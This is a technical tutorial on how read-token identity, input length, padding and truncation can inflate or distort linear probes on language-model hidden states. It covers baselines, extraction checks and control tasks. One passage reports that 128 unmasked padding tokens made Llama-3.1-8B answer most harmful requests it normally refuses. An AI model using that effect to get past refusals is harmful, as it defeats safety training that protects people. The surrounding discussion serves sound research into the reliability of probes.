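# How token identity, input length and padding distort probes read at a single token

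## What a single-token probe reads, and when a surface feature misleads it

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a property of a text from the internal activations of a larger language model, which stays fixed. Researchers have used probes to test whether activations carry information about the truth of a statement, the malice of a request, or the correctness of code the model has yet to write. Many probes read the activations at a single token, usually the last. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common starting point for decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time, and cites earlier last-token studies of truthfulness, sentiment and lexical structure.

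Reading a probe at a single token is convenient because every input yields one vector, regardless of length. But that vector also depends on which token came last and how much text came before it, and a classifier can use both.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special markers, each with an ID in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each ID into a vector, and each layer then updates that vector. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer, so a 36-layer model that processes 60 tokens produces 2,160 hidden states. A single-token probe uses just one of these, and the token it comes from is called the read token.

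Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the hidden state at layer ℓ as a running sum (leaving out normalization steps):

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the input embedding. The MLP terms come from small networks that process each position separately, and the attention terms carry information from one position to another. The sum therefore includes the embedding of the token being read, though later terms can obscure it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to recover each input token from its hidden state. The classifiers were highly accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the network.

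In decoder-only models, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state of the fifth token does not depend on the sixth. Only the last token can draw on the whole input, which is the main reason to probe that token.

Attention on its own ignores word order, so models add an encoding of position. With learned absolute positions, the model adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the 50th token's initial hidden state includes the 50th position vector. Rotary positions don't change the embedding. Each attention layer rotates the vectors it compares by angles proportional to their positions, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them and their content. Under either scheme, the hidden state can contain information about input length.

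Padding and chat templates also affect which token comes last in an input. Software usually runs inputs in batches, and a batch is a rectangular array, so the software fills shorter sequences with padding tokens to a common length, the padded width. Careless code can then read the hidden state of a padding token instead of the last real token's. Conversational models use a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. With a template, the last token of a prompt is often a marker that every input shares. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts from a prompt whether the model will solve the problem, trains a separate probe at each template position after the user's instruction.

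### The probe and its score

A linear probe gives a hidden state h the score w·h + b, where w is a vector of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. Training picks w and b so that positive examples tend to score above negative ones. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), the probe is a logistic classifier of this form and the read token is generally a punctuation mark, so a judgement about a whole sentence comes from the hidden state of, say, its full stop.

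A probe's accuracy is the share of inputs it puts on the right side of a chosen threshold. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it can stay high while a probe with a fixed threshold fails on new data.

A high value on either measure shows that the label can be decoded from the hidden state on the data at hand. Barez and colleagues stress that the model may never use this information, and that the probe may have found something that only correlates with the property. For instance, a probe for parts of speech could be detecting word frequency.

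### When a surface feature inflates the score

Brain-imaging researchers met the same problem when they trained classifiers on scans. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable outside the researcher's primary interest that correlates with the target and that the imaging data encode. The definition carries over to language models. A surface feature can inflate a probe's score when two conditions hold together:

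- The probe can read the feature from the hidden state.
- The feature is associated with the label in the data.

For a probe to predict an input's class from length alone, the hidden state must contain some information about length, and the classes must differ in how common long and short inputs are.

The first condition concerns the model and the read token, and the second concerns the dataset, so the same kind of probe can be safe on one corpus and suspect on another. For example, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) probes for the difference between specious and plausible claims about methodology, and the specious texts are shorter in all three domains it covers. In one domain, they run to 379 tokens against 384 for the plausible texts, and a classifier that uses only length gets an AUC (the same quantity as AUROC) of 0.49, which is chance. In another, the lengths are 438 and 479 tokens, and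 the length-only classifier reaches 0.94. Pooling the three domains gives 0.81, which doesn't describe either of these two.

A feature that was unrelated to the label in training can still distort a probe's scores on new inputs. If a change in the input moves the hidden state from h to h + δ, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·δ, whatever the true label is. If every training input ended in a full stop, the probe had no examples showing that other endings are irrelevant, and the δ caused by a new ending may well point partly along w. If all scores shift by the same amount, their ranking is unchanged and a new threshold corrects the error, but if the shift varies between inputs, the ranking may change and a new threshold may not be enough.

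In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured such a shift on a probe that flags malicious prompts. The probe reads Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the marker that closes the user's turn, so the read token is always the same. The researchers left the training data clean and added ordinary typing errors to test prompts of both classes, including a full stop in place of a question mark, with an average of 3.3 character edits per prompt. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts, detection of malicious ones fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Malicious prompts fell below the threshold more readily than benign ones rose above it, and resetting the threshold could not restore the original performance. The combined errors are a stress test, and David and colleagues do not claim that they match how people type, but the result shows that a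 label-neutral change can harm a probe with near-perfect AUROC.

### Length alone at 80%

Take a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative inputs in which the positives tend to be longer.

| | More than 50 tokens | 50 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive inputs | 80 | 20 |
| Negative inputs | 20 | 80 |

A rule that labels every input of more than 50 tokens positive and the rest negative correctly classifies 80 positives and 80 negatives, or 80% of the 200 inputs. Its AUROC is also 0.80. A random positive is long and a random negative is short 64% of the time, and the two fall in the same length group 32% of the time. AUROC counts each tie as half, which gives 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

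Suppose a probe on the hidden state reaches 82% accuracy. That is well above chance, but the probe gets only four more answers right in 200 than the length rule does. The sampling error on such an accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points, so the probe may have learned little beyond length.

The probe may also have learned something else, and you can't tell which from the total number of correct answers. One probe with 164 correct answers could follow length, getting all 160 inputs right where length gives the right label and only 4 of the other 40. A second probe could be equally accurate on both groups, with about 131 of the 160 and 33 of the 40 right. You can distinguish them by their accuracy on the short positives and long negatives, which are the 40 inputs where length gives the wrong label, or by testing them on data where length relates differently to the label. If accuracy within each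 group stayed the same, the first probe would fall to 55% on a set where half of each class is long, and to 28% on a set with the association reversed (20 long positives and 80 long negatives). The second would stay at 82% on both.

The length rule in this example is a shortcut-only baseline, a classifier that receives only the suspected confound. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) describe the same comparison for brain scans in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, where they call it "prediction from confound". They worry that patients move more in the scanner than healthy participants do, so a costly biomarker could end up measuring head motion.

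Earlier probing work compared probes with other baselines. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists guessing the majority class, classifiers on simpler representations such as static word embeddings, and probes on a randomized version of the model. It also covers control tasks, which give words random labels to measure how much a probe can memorize. A shortcut-only baseline is narrower than any of these because it measures how well one suspected shortcut predicts the label on its own.

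*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether a model's code will pass its tests. A baseline that uses only prompt length has an AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe, so length predicts the outcome, but much less well than the probe does. The baseline has to use the surface feature suspected of misleading the probe. For agents that work over many turns, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a baseline with three inputs: the absolute position of the read token, the logarithm of that position, and the number of turns so far. To check for the influence of vocabulary, *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares a probe for the capabilities a query requires with text-only classifiers. On 220 queries with misleading surface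 cues, the probe is right 79% of the time and the text classifiers about 62%.

A probe can score below a length baseline and still detect something other than length. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests three probes on sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector, for information about how many propositions the sentence contains. Token count alone correlates with the human annotation at 0.810, higher than two of the three probes. Yet on pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens, where counting tokens cannot help, the probes still pick correctly at rates of 0.669 to 0.710, against 0.5 for chance. The baseline comparison therefore shows only how much length could contribute to a probe's score, which may be more than it actually contributes.

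### When length is part of the property

Whether length is a confound depends on what the probe is meant to show. A hard mathematics problem may need a longer statement than an easy one, because it has more conditions to set out. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that probes recover human difficulty ratings for competition problems with a rank correlation of up to 0.88. If part of that correlation came from problem length, it would hardly matter to someone who wants to send hard problems to a stronger model, since length is a legitimate clue to difficulty, although counting tokens would take less computation. It would matter to someone who claims that the model represents difficulty as such, because that claim concerns the correlation that remains among problems of similar length.

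Whether a variable is a confound depends on the question the probe is meant to answer. Snoek and colleagues use the example of a study that decodes schizophrenia from brain scans. Substance abuse is a confound in that study because it also affects grey matter and is more common among patients. If the aim were to decode substance abuse from the same scans, schizophrenia would be the confound. Researchers therefore have to settle the question before they choose a control. If a probe's target partly consists of length, removing length also removes signal.

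Even a surface feature that is a real signal can predict well on one dataset and poorly on another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) studies the length of a model's output, rather than its input, as a sign of whether the answer is correct. Output length reaches an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of competition problems, and the paper argues that it is a real signal. On multiple-choice questions its AUROC ranges from 0.521 to 0.798, and it is the least portable of all the signals the paper measures. Someone who cares only about prediction can therefore use length, but only while it relates to the label in new inputs as it did in the old ones.

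Surface features can mislead a single-token probe in three ways. The identity of the read token matters if, for example, positive inputs tend to end in a question mark and negative ones in a full stop. The amount of preceding text affects the read token's hidden state through the position encoding and attention. Padding can change the read token's position, or replace its hidden state with that of a filler token, if the extraction code handles it badly.

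## Extracting the right hidden state from padded batches

Padding is not part of the text, so correct extraction code can remove almost all of its effect on a probe. But mistakes are easy to make because the last real token's column depends on where the software puts the padding and on the length of each input.

### Finding the last real token

When the software pads a batch to a width of 8 tokens, it adds three padding tokens to a five-token input, t1 to t5, either after the text (right padding) or before it (left padding). It also produces an attention mask, a row with a one for each real token and a zero for each padding token. The model uses this mask to keep tokens from attending to padding.

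| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right padding | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | pad | pad | pad |
| Its attention mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left padding | pad | pad | pad | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 |
| Its attention mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Python, index -1 means the last element, so code that takes the hidden state at index -1 reads column 7. That column holds t5 if the batch is left-padded, but a padding token if it is right-padded, in which case the code should read column 4.

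Right padding is a common default. TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer*, a widely used class for extracting activations, pads on the right unless the user changes the setting. Tokenizers in Hugging Face's Transformers library also pad on the right by default, according to SemanticDiff's copy of a change to that library, *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*. The change makes the library's text-generation tool pad on the left, because generation continues from the final column.

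Reading the last position whose attention-mask value is one works with either left or right padding. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, uses this rule to compare hidden states from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, which have different padding conventions.

A similar rule counts the ones in the mask and subtracts one. *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) uses it to avoid reading padding in right-padded batches, where it correctly gives 5 − 1 = 4. With left padding, column 4 holds t2. The error is worse for a left-padded input of three tokens. Its text occupies columns 5 to 7, but the rule gives column 2, a padding token that comes before the text and so contains no information about it.

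Searching for padding by token ID can also fail, because a tokenizer may use the same ID for padding and for a marker at the start or end of a text, as SemanticDiff notes for Qwen3. The search then matches real markers as well as padding. The tokenizer's own attention mask avoids this ambiguity.

### Why the error can go unnoticed

Padding positions can attend to the text, because the attention mask only blocks attention to padding. In a causal model with right padding, column 7 comes after all five real tokens and can attend to each of them. Its hidden state combines the padding token's embedding with information from the text, so a probe trained on it may score well.

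The same mistake is usually noticeable in text generation. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *The effect of padding_side* couldn't understand why right padding changed a model's output when the mask already excluded the padding. Debugging showed that the code was predicting the next token from the final column, which held a padding token. The mistake is easier to miss with a probe, which returns only a score, because there is no reason to debug if the score is plausible.

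Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested classifiers that read a fixed column instead of the last real token. They moved the padding and counted how many of 64 predicted labels changed. For a classifier built on BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions, always reading the last column changed 3 labels. For one built on GPT-2, a causal model, always reading the first column changed all 64 when the padding moved from one side to the other. An error that changes 3 labels in 64 would be hard to spot from accuracy alone.

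Reading index -1 in a right-padded batch also gives the probe information about input length. The code reads the real last token of the longest input in the batch, but a padding token for every shorter input. If positive inputs tend to be longer, the code will read real tokens more often for them than for negative inputs. The probe may then fail in use, where inputs often arrive one at a time and have no padding.

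### Two ways to number positions

Left padding may also change the position numbers that the model assigns to the text, so reading the correct column isn't always enough. Let L be the number of real tokens and T the padded width. If the software numbers positions by column, the real tokens get positions T − L to T − 1. The five tokens above get 3 to 7, and in a batch of width 12 they would get 7 to 11. If the software counts only the real tokens, they get positions 0 to L − 1, so the five tokens get 0 to 4 at any width.

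In the Hugging Face forum post *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi reported how column numbering changed the output of GPT-2, which uses learned absolute positions. The model continued a sentence about a cute dog sensibly without padding, but repeated the word "hello" when given four padding tokens on the left and a correct attention mask. A reply pointed out that wangkuiyi hadn't set the position numbers, which should stay the same for each word however much padding precedes it.

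In another thread, *Batch generation with GPT2*, a contributor to the library explained that GPT-2 had numbered positions by column, starting from 0, even when some columns held padding. The contributor changed the generation function to compute positions from the attention mask. A user later observed in the same thread that training doesn't call that function, so a plain forward pass of GPT-2 still counted padding columns. Probe extraction usually relies on plain forward passes too. Because library versions differ, it is safer to supply the position numbers explicitly. The running total of the attention mask, minus one, gives 0 to 4 for the five real tokens, whichever side the padding is on.

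### When padded width makes no difference

Kasa and colleagues prove a theorem about when extra left padding has no effect. It compares two left-padded versions of the same text, where the second has s more padding columns, so that every real token moves s columns to the right. Write Φ(i, j) for the contribution that positions i and j make to the computation between two tokens. The classifier's outputs are identical at both widths, in exact arithmetic, if five conditions hold:

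- Every positional contribution stays the same under a common shift: Φ(i + s, j + s) = Φ(i, j).
- The mask excludes padding from every attention step and from any averaging over tokens.
- The classifier reads its output from the same real token.
- Any cached computation uses one consistent set of position numbers.
- No other operation depends on a token's column.

The proof goes layer by layer. Extra padding does not change the real tokens' embeddings or, under the first condition, their positional terms, so the first layer's input for those tokens is the same. The mask ensures that each real token attends to the same real tokens as before, so the first layer's outputs for them are also the same, and the argument repeats for every later layer. Because the proof covers every real token's hidden state at every layer, it applies to a probe on a frozen model as well as to a trained classifier.

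Rotary positions meet the first condition. Let R(i) be the rotation for position i. A query vector q at position i and a key vector k at position j then have the attention score:

⟨R(i)q, R(j)k⟩ = ⟨q, R(j − i)k⟩

The right-hand side depends only on the distance j − i. In the example, t1 and t5 move from columns 3 and 7 to columns 7 and 11 when the width grows from 8 to 12, but stay four positions apart. Numbering by order also meets the condition, because the position numbers don't change.

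Learned absolute positions fail the condition if the software numbers them by column. The initial hidden state of t5 is its embedding plus a trained position vector, which is the one for position 7 at width 8 and the one for position 11 at width 12. Masking can't correct this, because the changed vectors belong to the text tokens, not the padding. The model receives a different input, although the final outputs could still agree.

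The theorem concerns padding alone, and a hidden state can still reflect how many real tokens precede it.

### How often padding changed a label

To measure the effect, Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers from scratch, using four designs based on BERT or GPT-2, three model sizes, five datasets (covering sentiment, news topics and emotions) and three random seeds. They then ran each classifier on the same texts twice, once padded to a fixed maximum width and once padded only to the longest text in the batch. The GPT-2 designs used left padding with positions numbered by column, and the BERT designs used right padding.

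They ran the same comparison on Qwen3 and ModernBERT, two pretrained models with rotary positions, after fine-tuning them for classification. The table shows how many predicted labels changed with the padded width.

| | Learned absolute positions | Rotary positions |
|---|---|---|
| Left padding | GPT-2 designs: 35,591 of 176,778 (20.1%) | Qwen3: 0 of 29,463 |
| Right padding | BERT designs: 0 of 176,778 | ModernBERT: 0 of 29,463 |

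Left padding therefore does not cause the changes by itself. GPT-2 and BERT differ in more than their padding, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of position numbering, but a further experiment by Kasa and colleagues does. They trained new GPT-2 classifiers with positions numbered by order and tested them the same way, and none of 25,986 labels changed with the padded width. When they switched those classifiers back to column numbering, 5,769 labels changed.

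Changing the numbering only after training was less successful. Among 15 classifiers fine-tuned from the public GPT-2, it left one changed label in 29,463, but five of the classifiers began to predict the same class for every input, which made their labels stable but useless. The choice is different for someone building a probe on a frozen model, because numbering by order gives the text the same positions it would have without padding.

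Predicted labels also understate how much the scores changed. In 218,439 comparisons, changing the padding policy altered 18.5% of decisions based on a fixed score threshold, a higher rate than for predicted labels. Stable labels therefore don't show that padding is harmless for a probe that flags inputs scoring above a threshold.

Kasa and colleagues studied trained classifiers, not probes trained on a frozen model. The theorem also applies to probes because it covers the hidden states themselves, but the 20.1% rate does not carry over. A probe could be more or less sensitive to padding, depending on how closely its weight vector aligns with the direction in which padding moves the hidden state.

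*Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that the padding side need not matter. It reports results for two Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on a set of language-understanding tasks. With causal attention, the smaller model averaged 88.4 with left padding and 88.6 with right padding, while the larger averaged 90.6 and 90.4. But fine-tuning lets a model adapt to its padding, so these results don't show that a frozen model would tolerate a padding mistake.

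### Rounding and batch shape

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, hidden states may differ slightly between batches. Computers round each intermediate result, so the order of addition affects the total, and on graphics processors that order depends partly on the batch's shape. This effect is separate from position numbering, because the model's input stays the same.

Kasa and colleagues found that the effect of batch shape on a model's predictions depends heavily on numerical precision. In 32-bit precision, changing only the batch shape altered none of 226,104 labels and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run large models, it moved probabilities by as much as 56.7 percentage points. Labels changed mostly where the two leading classes were nearly tied. When the gap between the two classes' raw scores, before conversion to probabilities,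 was below 0.01, 30.6% of labels changed, compared with 0.18% when the gap was 0.25 or more. The 56.7-point change occurred in the wide-gap group and did not change the label.

Hidden states can differ too, and it may be hard to tell whether rounding or a bug is the cause. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026), which uses a coding model's hidden states to decide what text to prune, compares hidden states from two extraction paths. Most matched closely, but some had a cosine similarity below 0.98, and the lowest was 0.33 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular). The paper attributes these cases to bf16 rounding and different attention software. That may be right, but 0.33 is very low for rounding to produce. Repeating the comparison in 32-bit precision would be a good test, because it should remove almost all rounding differences but would not remove an indexing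 error.

### Padding without a mask

If the code omits the attention mask or sets it wrongly, left padding becomes part of the input. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes the effect on attention. An attention head averages vectors from the positions it can attend to, giving a position with attention score x a weight of e^x and then scaling the weights to sum to one. If the real tokens have total weight Z before scaling and the visible padding has total weight Z_P, the real tokens' share of the average falls from 1 to Z / (Z + Z_P).

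Suppose every position has the same attention score. With five real tokens and three padding tokens, the real tokens get 5/8 of the attention, or 62.5%. With 128 padding tokens, they get 5/133, or less than 4%. Trained models don't spread their attention so evenly, so the effect varies from model to model.

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and deliberately set the mask to treat them as real input. They measured the change in the hidden states on 128 harmless prompts, using the cosine similarity between the padded and unpadded versions, averaged over all layers.

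Similarity fell most in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Gemma models were much more stable. Himelstein and colleagues also checked how well the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts separated into two clusters. The separation became slightly weaker in most models, but the degree of separation had no clear relationship with the amount of padding. A probe for harmful prompts might therefore still work with some unmasked padding, though they did not train one.

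Four or more unmasked padding tokens sharply reduced the quality of text from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Qwen-1.8B. Llama-3.1-8B refused most harmful requests when given fewer than 32 padding tokens, but gave harmful answers to 77.5% of them when given 128. If a researcher labels prompts by how the model normally responds and then extracts hidden states with unmasked padding, the labels and the hidden states may correspond to different behaviour.

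With right padding, the causal mask already prevents real tokens from attending to the padding after them, so their hidden states are correct even without an attention mask. The real tokens of an input of length L also stay in columns 0 to L − 1, whatever the padded width. Since probing doesn't require generation, right padding combined with reading the last real token is a sound default for causal models.

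### How padded width can reveal the label

Padding becomes a confound when its effect on the hidden state differs between classes. The simplest case is running all the positive inputs in one batch and all the negative inputs in another. Suppose the longest positive has 60 tokens and the longest negative has 40. With left padding and column numbering, the last token gets position 59 in every positive and position 39 in every negative. In a model with learned absolute positions, a probe could separate the classes by the difference between those two position vectors.

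The two classes can differ in padding even if their typical lengths are the same, because a single 60-token text among the positives is enough to set the width for its whole batch. Testing on held-out inputs won't expose the problem if the researcher also extracts those in separate batches by class, since padding then predicts the class as reliably in the test set as in training.

Other extraction errors can leak the batch width in the same way. If left padding is unmasked, an input of L tokens comes after T − L visible padding tokens, and a wider batch adds more of them. If the code reads index -1 with right padding, it gets a padding token T − L positions after the last text token, and even rotary positions can encode that distance.

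Correct extraction closes these routes, apart from rounding differences due to batch shape. The content of the other inputs in a batch normally has no effect. Kasa and colleagues replaced those inputs while keeping the batch shape fixed and found bit-for-bit identical outputs, except with a form of 8-bit compression that computes one scaling factor from the whole batch. With that compression and batches of 256, replacing the other inputs changed 14 of 384 labels for a GPT-2 classifier. Fixing the scaling factor in advance removed the effect. When the scaling factor is computed from the whole batch, putting each class in separate batches could leak information about the class even at equal widths.

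Padding can also enter after extraction. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) collects a hidden state at each step of a model's answer and fills the sequence with zeros up to 96 steps, so that every array is the same size. The number of zero rows reveals the length of any answer under 96 steps, and a probe on the whole array could use that length. A probe on one hidden state avoids this particular problem.

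### Checking the extraction

The most direct check is to extract hidden states for the same inputs twice, once in a padded batch and once with each input run alone. An input run alone has no padding, so its last column holds its last real token and both numbering schemes agree. The check should include short inputs in a wide batch and use 32-bit precision, where correct code gives nearly identical hidden states. It also helps to introduce a deliberate error, such as reading the wrong column, and confirm that the comparison detects it. Kasa and colleagues likewise require a deliberately vulnerable case before they trust a finding of no change.

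Some mistakes affect both versions equally, so the next step is to turn the IDs of the tokens that were read back into text. Counting these tokens in each class shows whether the code read padding or stopped one token early.

Off-by-one errors often come from special tokens. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in the published code of an earlier detector, Attention Tracker. For several models, the tokenizer added a beginning-of-text token when the chat template had already inserted one, which shifted every later token one position to the right of where the code expected it. In such a sequence, a probe that computes its read position from the length of the original text would read one token too early. Decoding the tokens it reads would reveal the error.

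The number of hidden states should also match the number of input tokens. Inference software may cache its computation for a shared prefix and reuse it for later inputs. *SWE-Pruner Pro* reports that one such system then returned hidden states only for the tokens after the cached prefix, without warning. An index counted from the start of the input would point to the wrong token.

Classes should be mixed at random across batches, or every batch should have the same fixed width. If the mixing worked, a shortcut-only baseline that receives just the padded width should have an AUROC close to 0.5. In the example with widths of 60 and 40, it would be 1. Some software groups inputs of similar length to save computation. That option is worth turning off because it makes the padded width track length even when each batch contains both classes. Mixing only breaks the link between width and label,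 so the code still has to read the right token.

Truncating inputs that exceed the maximum length can also change what the probe reads. Cutting from the right makes the probe read a token from the middle of the text, and an input in a chat template may lose the closing marker that every other input shares. Cutting from the left keeps the real ending, but the model never processes the beginning. If 30% of positives and 5% of negatives are too long, cutting from the right makes the probe read a mid-text token six times as often for positives as for negatives. Counting the truncated inputs in each class reveals such an imbalance. Raising the limit or removing overlong inputs from both classes avoids truncation, but removal also changes which texts the probe's score describes.

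## Controlling for the identity of the read token

Even when the code reads the correct position, the token there may differ between classes, which can give the probe a shortcut. The shortcut helps the probe more when the hidden state preserves the token's identity well and when that identity correlates strongly with the label.

### How long a token stays recognizable

A hidden state is a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts from the token's embedding. If two inputs end in different tokens, with embeddings e_a and e_b, a linear probe with weights w would therefore give them scores that differ by w·(e_a − e_b) before the model had processed any context.

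Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured how well word identity can be predicted at each layer in 25 models and six languages. They trained classifiers to predict a word's lexeme, its dictionary form, so that "walk" and "walked" count as the same. For words split into several tokens, they read the last token. In English, the linear classifier's accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and fell with depth, most in models such as BERT and least in large decoder-only models. Accuracy dropped furthest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, while in Russian and Chinese it was still 0.6 to 0.8 in later layers.

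The same study trained classifiers on the attention outputs alone. In the middle layers, these recovered the lexeme with an accuracy of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the residual stream. This gap would be expected if the residual stream carries the word's own embedding forward while attention brings in information from other words.

Choosing a deeper layer is still a weak defence against a token shortcut. The lexeme classifier chooses among very many classes, and rare words cause most of its errors. A probe that exploits punctuation only has to tell two very common tokens apart, which may remain easy well beyond the layers where lexeme accuracy falls. Li and Subramani's linear classifiers also recovered English grammatical features such as tense and number with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at almost every depth. If positive inputs end in plural nouns more often than negative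 ones, a probe could use that difference at almost any layer.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that the loss of identity also depends on the token's role. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the next one or one of the three before it. The training data was ordinary text, and they tested the probes on names such as "Star Wars" and on words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. At the last token of such a name or word, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply within the early layers. Other tokens, including the earlier tokens of the same name, had no such drop.

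Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model combines the pieces into one unit of meaning and overwrites the individual tokens. A single-token probe may therefore still recognize a final full stop at a depth where it can no longer recognize the last piece of a long name. But losing the piece does little to prevent shortcuts, because information about the whole name may replace it. A probe that can no longer detect "Wars" may detect "Star Wars", and can use that name to tell the classes apart if it is more common in one of them.

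### Scoring the probe within each ending

A dataset might contain 100 true statements, 90 ending in a full stop and 10 in an exclamation mark, and 100 false ones, 30 ending in a full stop and 70 in an exclamation mark. A rule that labels every statement with a full stop true and the rest false gets 90 + 70 = 160 right, or 80%. The table shows two probes that each get 170 right, or 85%.

| | Statements | Probe A correct | Probe B correct |
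|---|---|---|---|
| True, full stop | 90 | 89 | 77 |
| False, full stop | 30 | 9 | 25 |
| True, exclamation mark | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| False, exclamation mark | 70 | 69 | 60 |

Plain accuracy within each ending can mislead when most statements with that ending have the same label. Calling every full-stop statement true would give 75% accuracy, and calling every exclamation-mark statement false would give 87.5%. Probe A does better than this by only about 7 and 2.5 percentage points, getting 98 of the 120 full-stop statements right (82%) and 72 of the 80 exclamation-mark statements (90%).

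Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Within the full-stop group, probe A scores (89/90 + 9/30)/2, or 64%, and probe B scores 84%. Within the exclamation-mark group, they score 64% and 83%. Probe A has therefore learned something beyond punctuation, but much less than probe B. The exclamation-mark group contains only ten true statements, so probe B's 83% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Collecting more true statements that end in exclamation marks would improve this estimate more than adding statements at random.

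AUROC allows the same comparison without a threshold. Of the 10,000 pairs of one true and one false statement, 2,700 share a full stop and 700 share an exclamation mark. The within-ending AUROC is the share of these 3,400 pairs in which the true statement scores higher. In 6,300 of the remaining pairs, the true statement has the full stop and the false one the exclamation mark, and in 300 it is the other way round. If a probe always scores full stops above exclamation marks and has a within-ending AUROC of r, its overall AUROC is:

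0.63 + 0.34r

With r = 0.5, which is chance, the overall AUROC is 0.80, and with r = 0.7 it is 0.87. A probe can therefore have a high overall AUROC with only a modest ability to tell true statements from false ones with the same ending.

Scoring within endings evaluates the probe as trained, but training on confounded data may have put weight on punctuation that could have gone to other features. To find out what else in the hidden state the probe could use, the researcher can retrain it on a balanced subset. Keeping 30 true and 30 false statements with full stops, and 10 of each with exclamation marks, removes the association but leaves only 80 of the 200 statements. Weighting the statements so that each ending counts equally in both classes keeps all 200, but the probe then relies heavily on the ten statements with the rarest combination of ending and class. The researcher can also make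 the read token the same in every input.

### Control tasks and selectivity

With two endings, a table of four cells is enough. When the read token can be any of thousands of words, most cells are nearly empty, and a flexible probe might memorize the usual label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can do that. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe reads the hidden state of each word and assigns it one of 45 tags. The procedure has four steps:

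1. For each distinct word in the corpus, draw a tag at random, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real task.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

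A random tag is unrelated to grammar or meaning, so the probe can predict it only by identifying the word and using the tag it memorized for that word in training. For words that aren't in the training data, the probe can do no better than chance.

Hewitt and Liang used hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can also learn nonlinear rules.

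| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the control task, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorize. Even the linear probe learns 71.2% of the random tags, so using one does not prevent memorization. Dropout, which randomly zeroes part of a probe's input during training, was then the most popular way to limit probes' capacity to memorize, but it barely changed the large MLP's selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer and training on fewer sentences each improved selectivity a great deal.

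Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may account for its small lead in accuracy.

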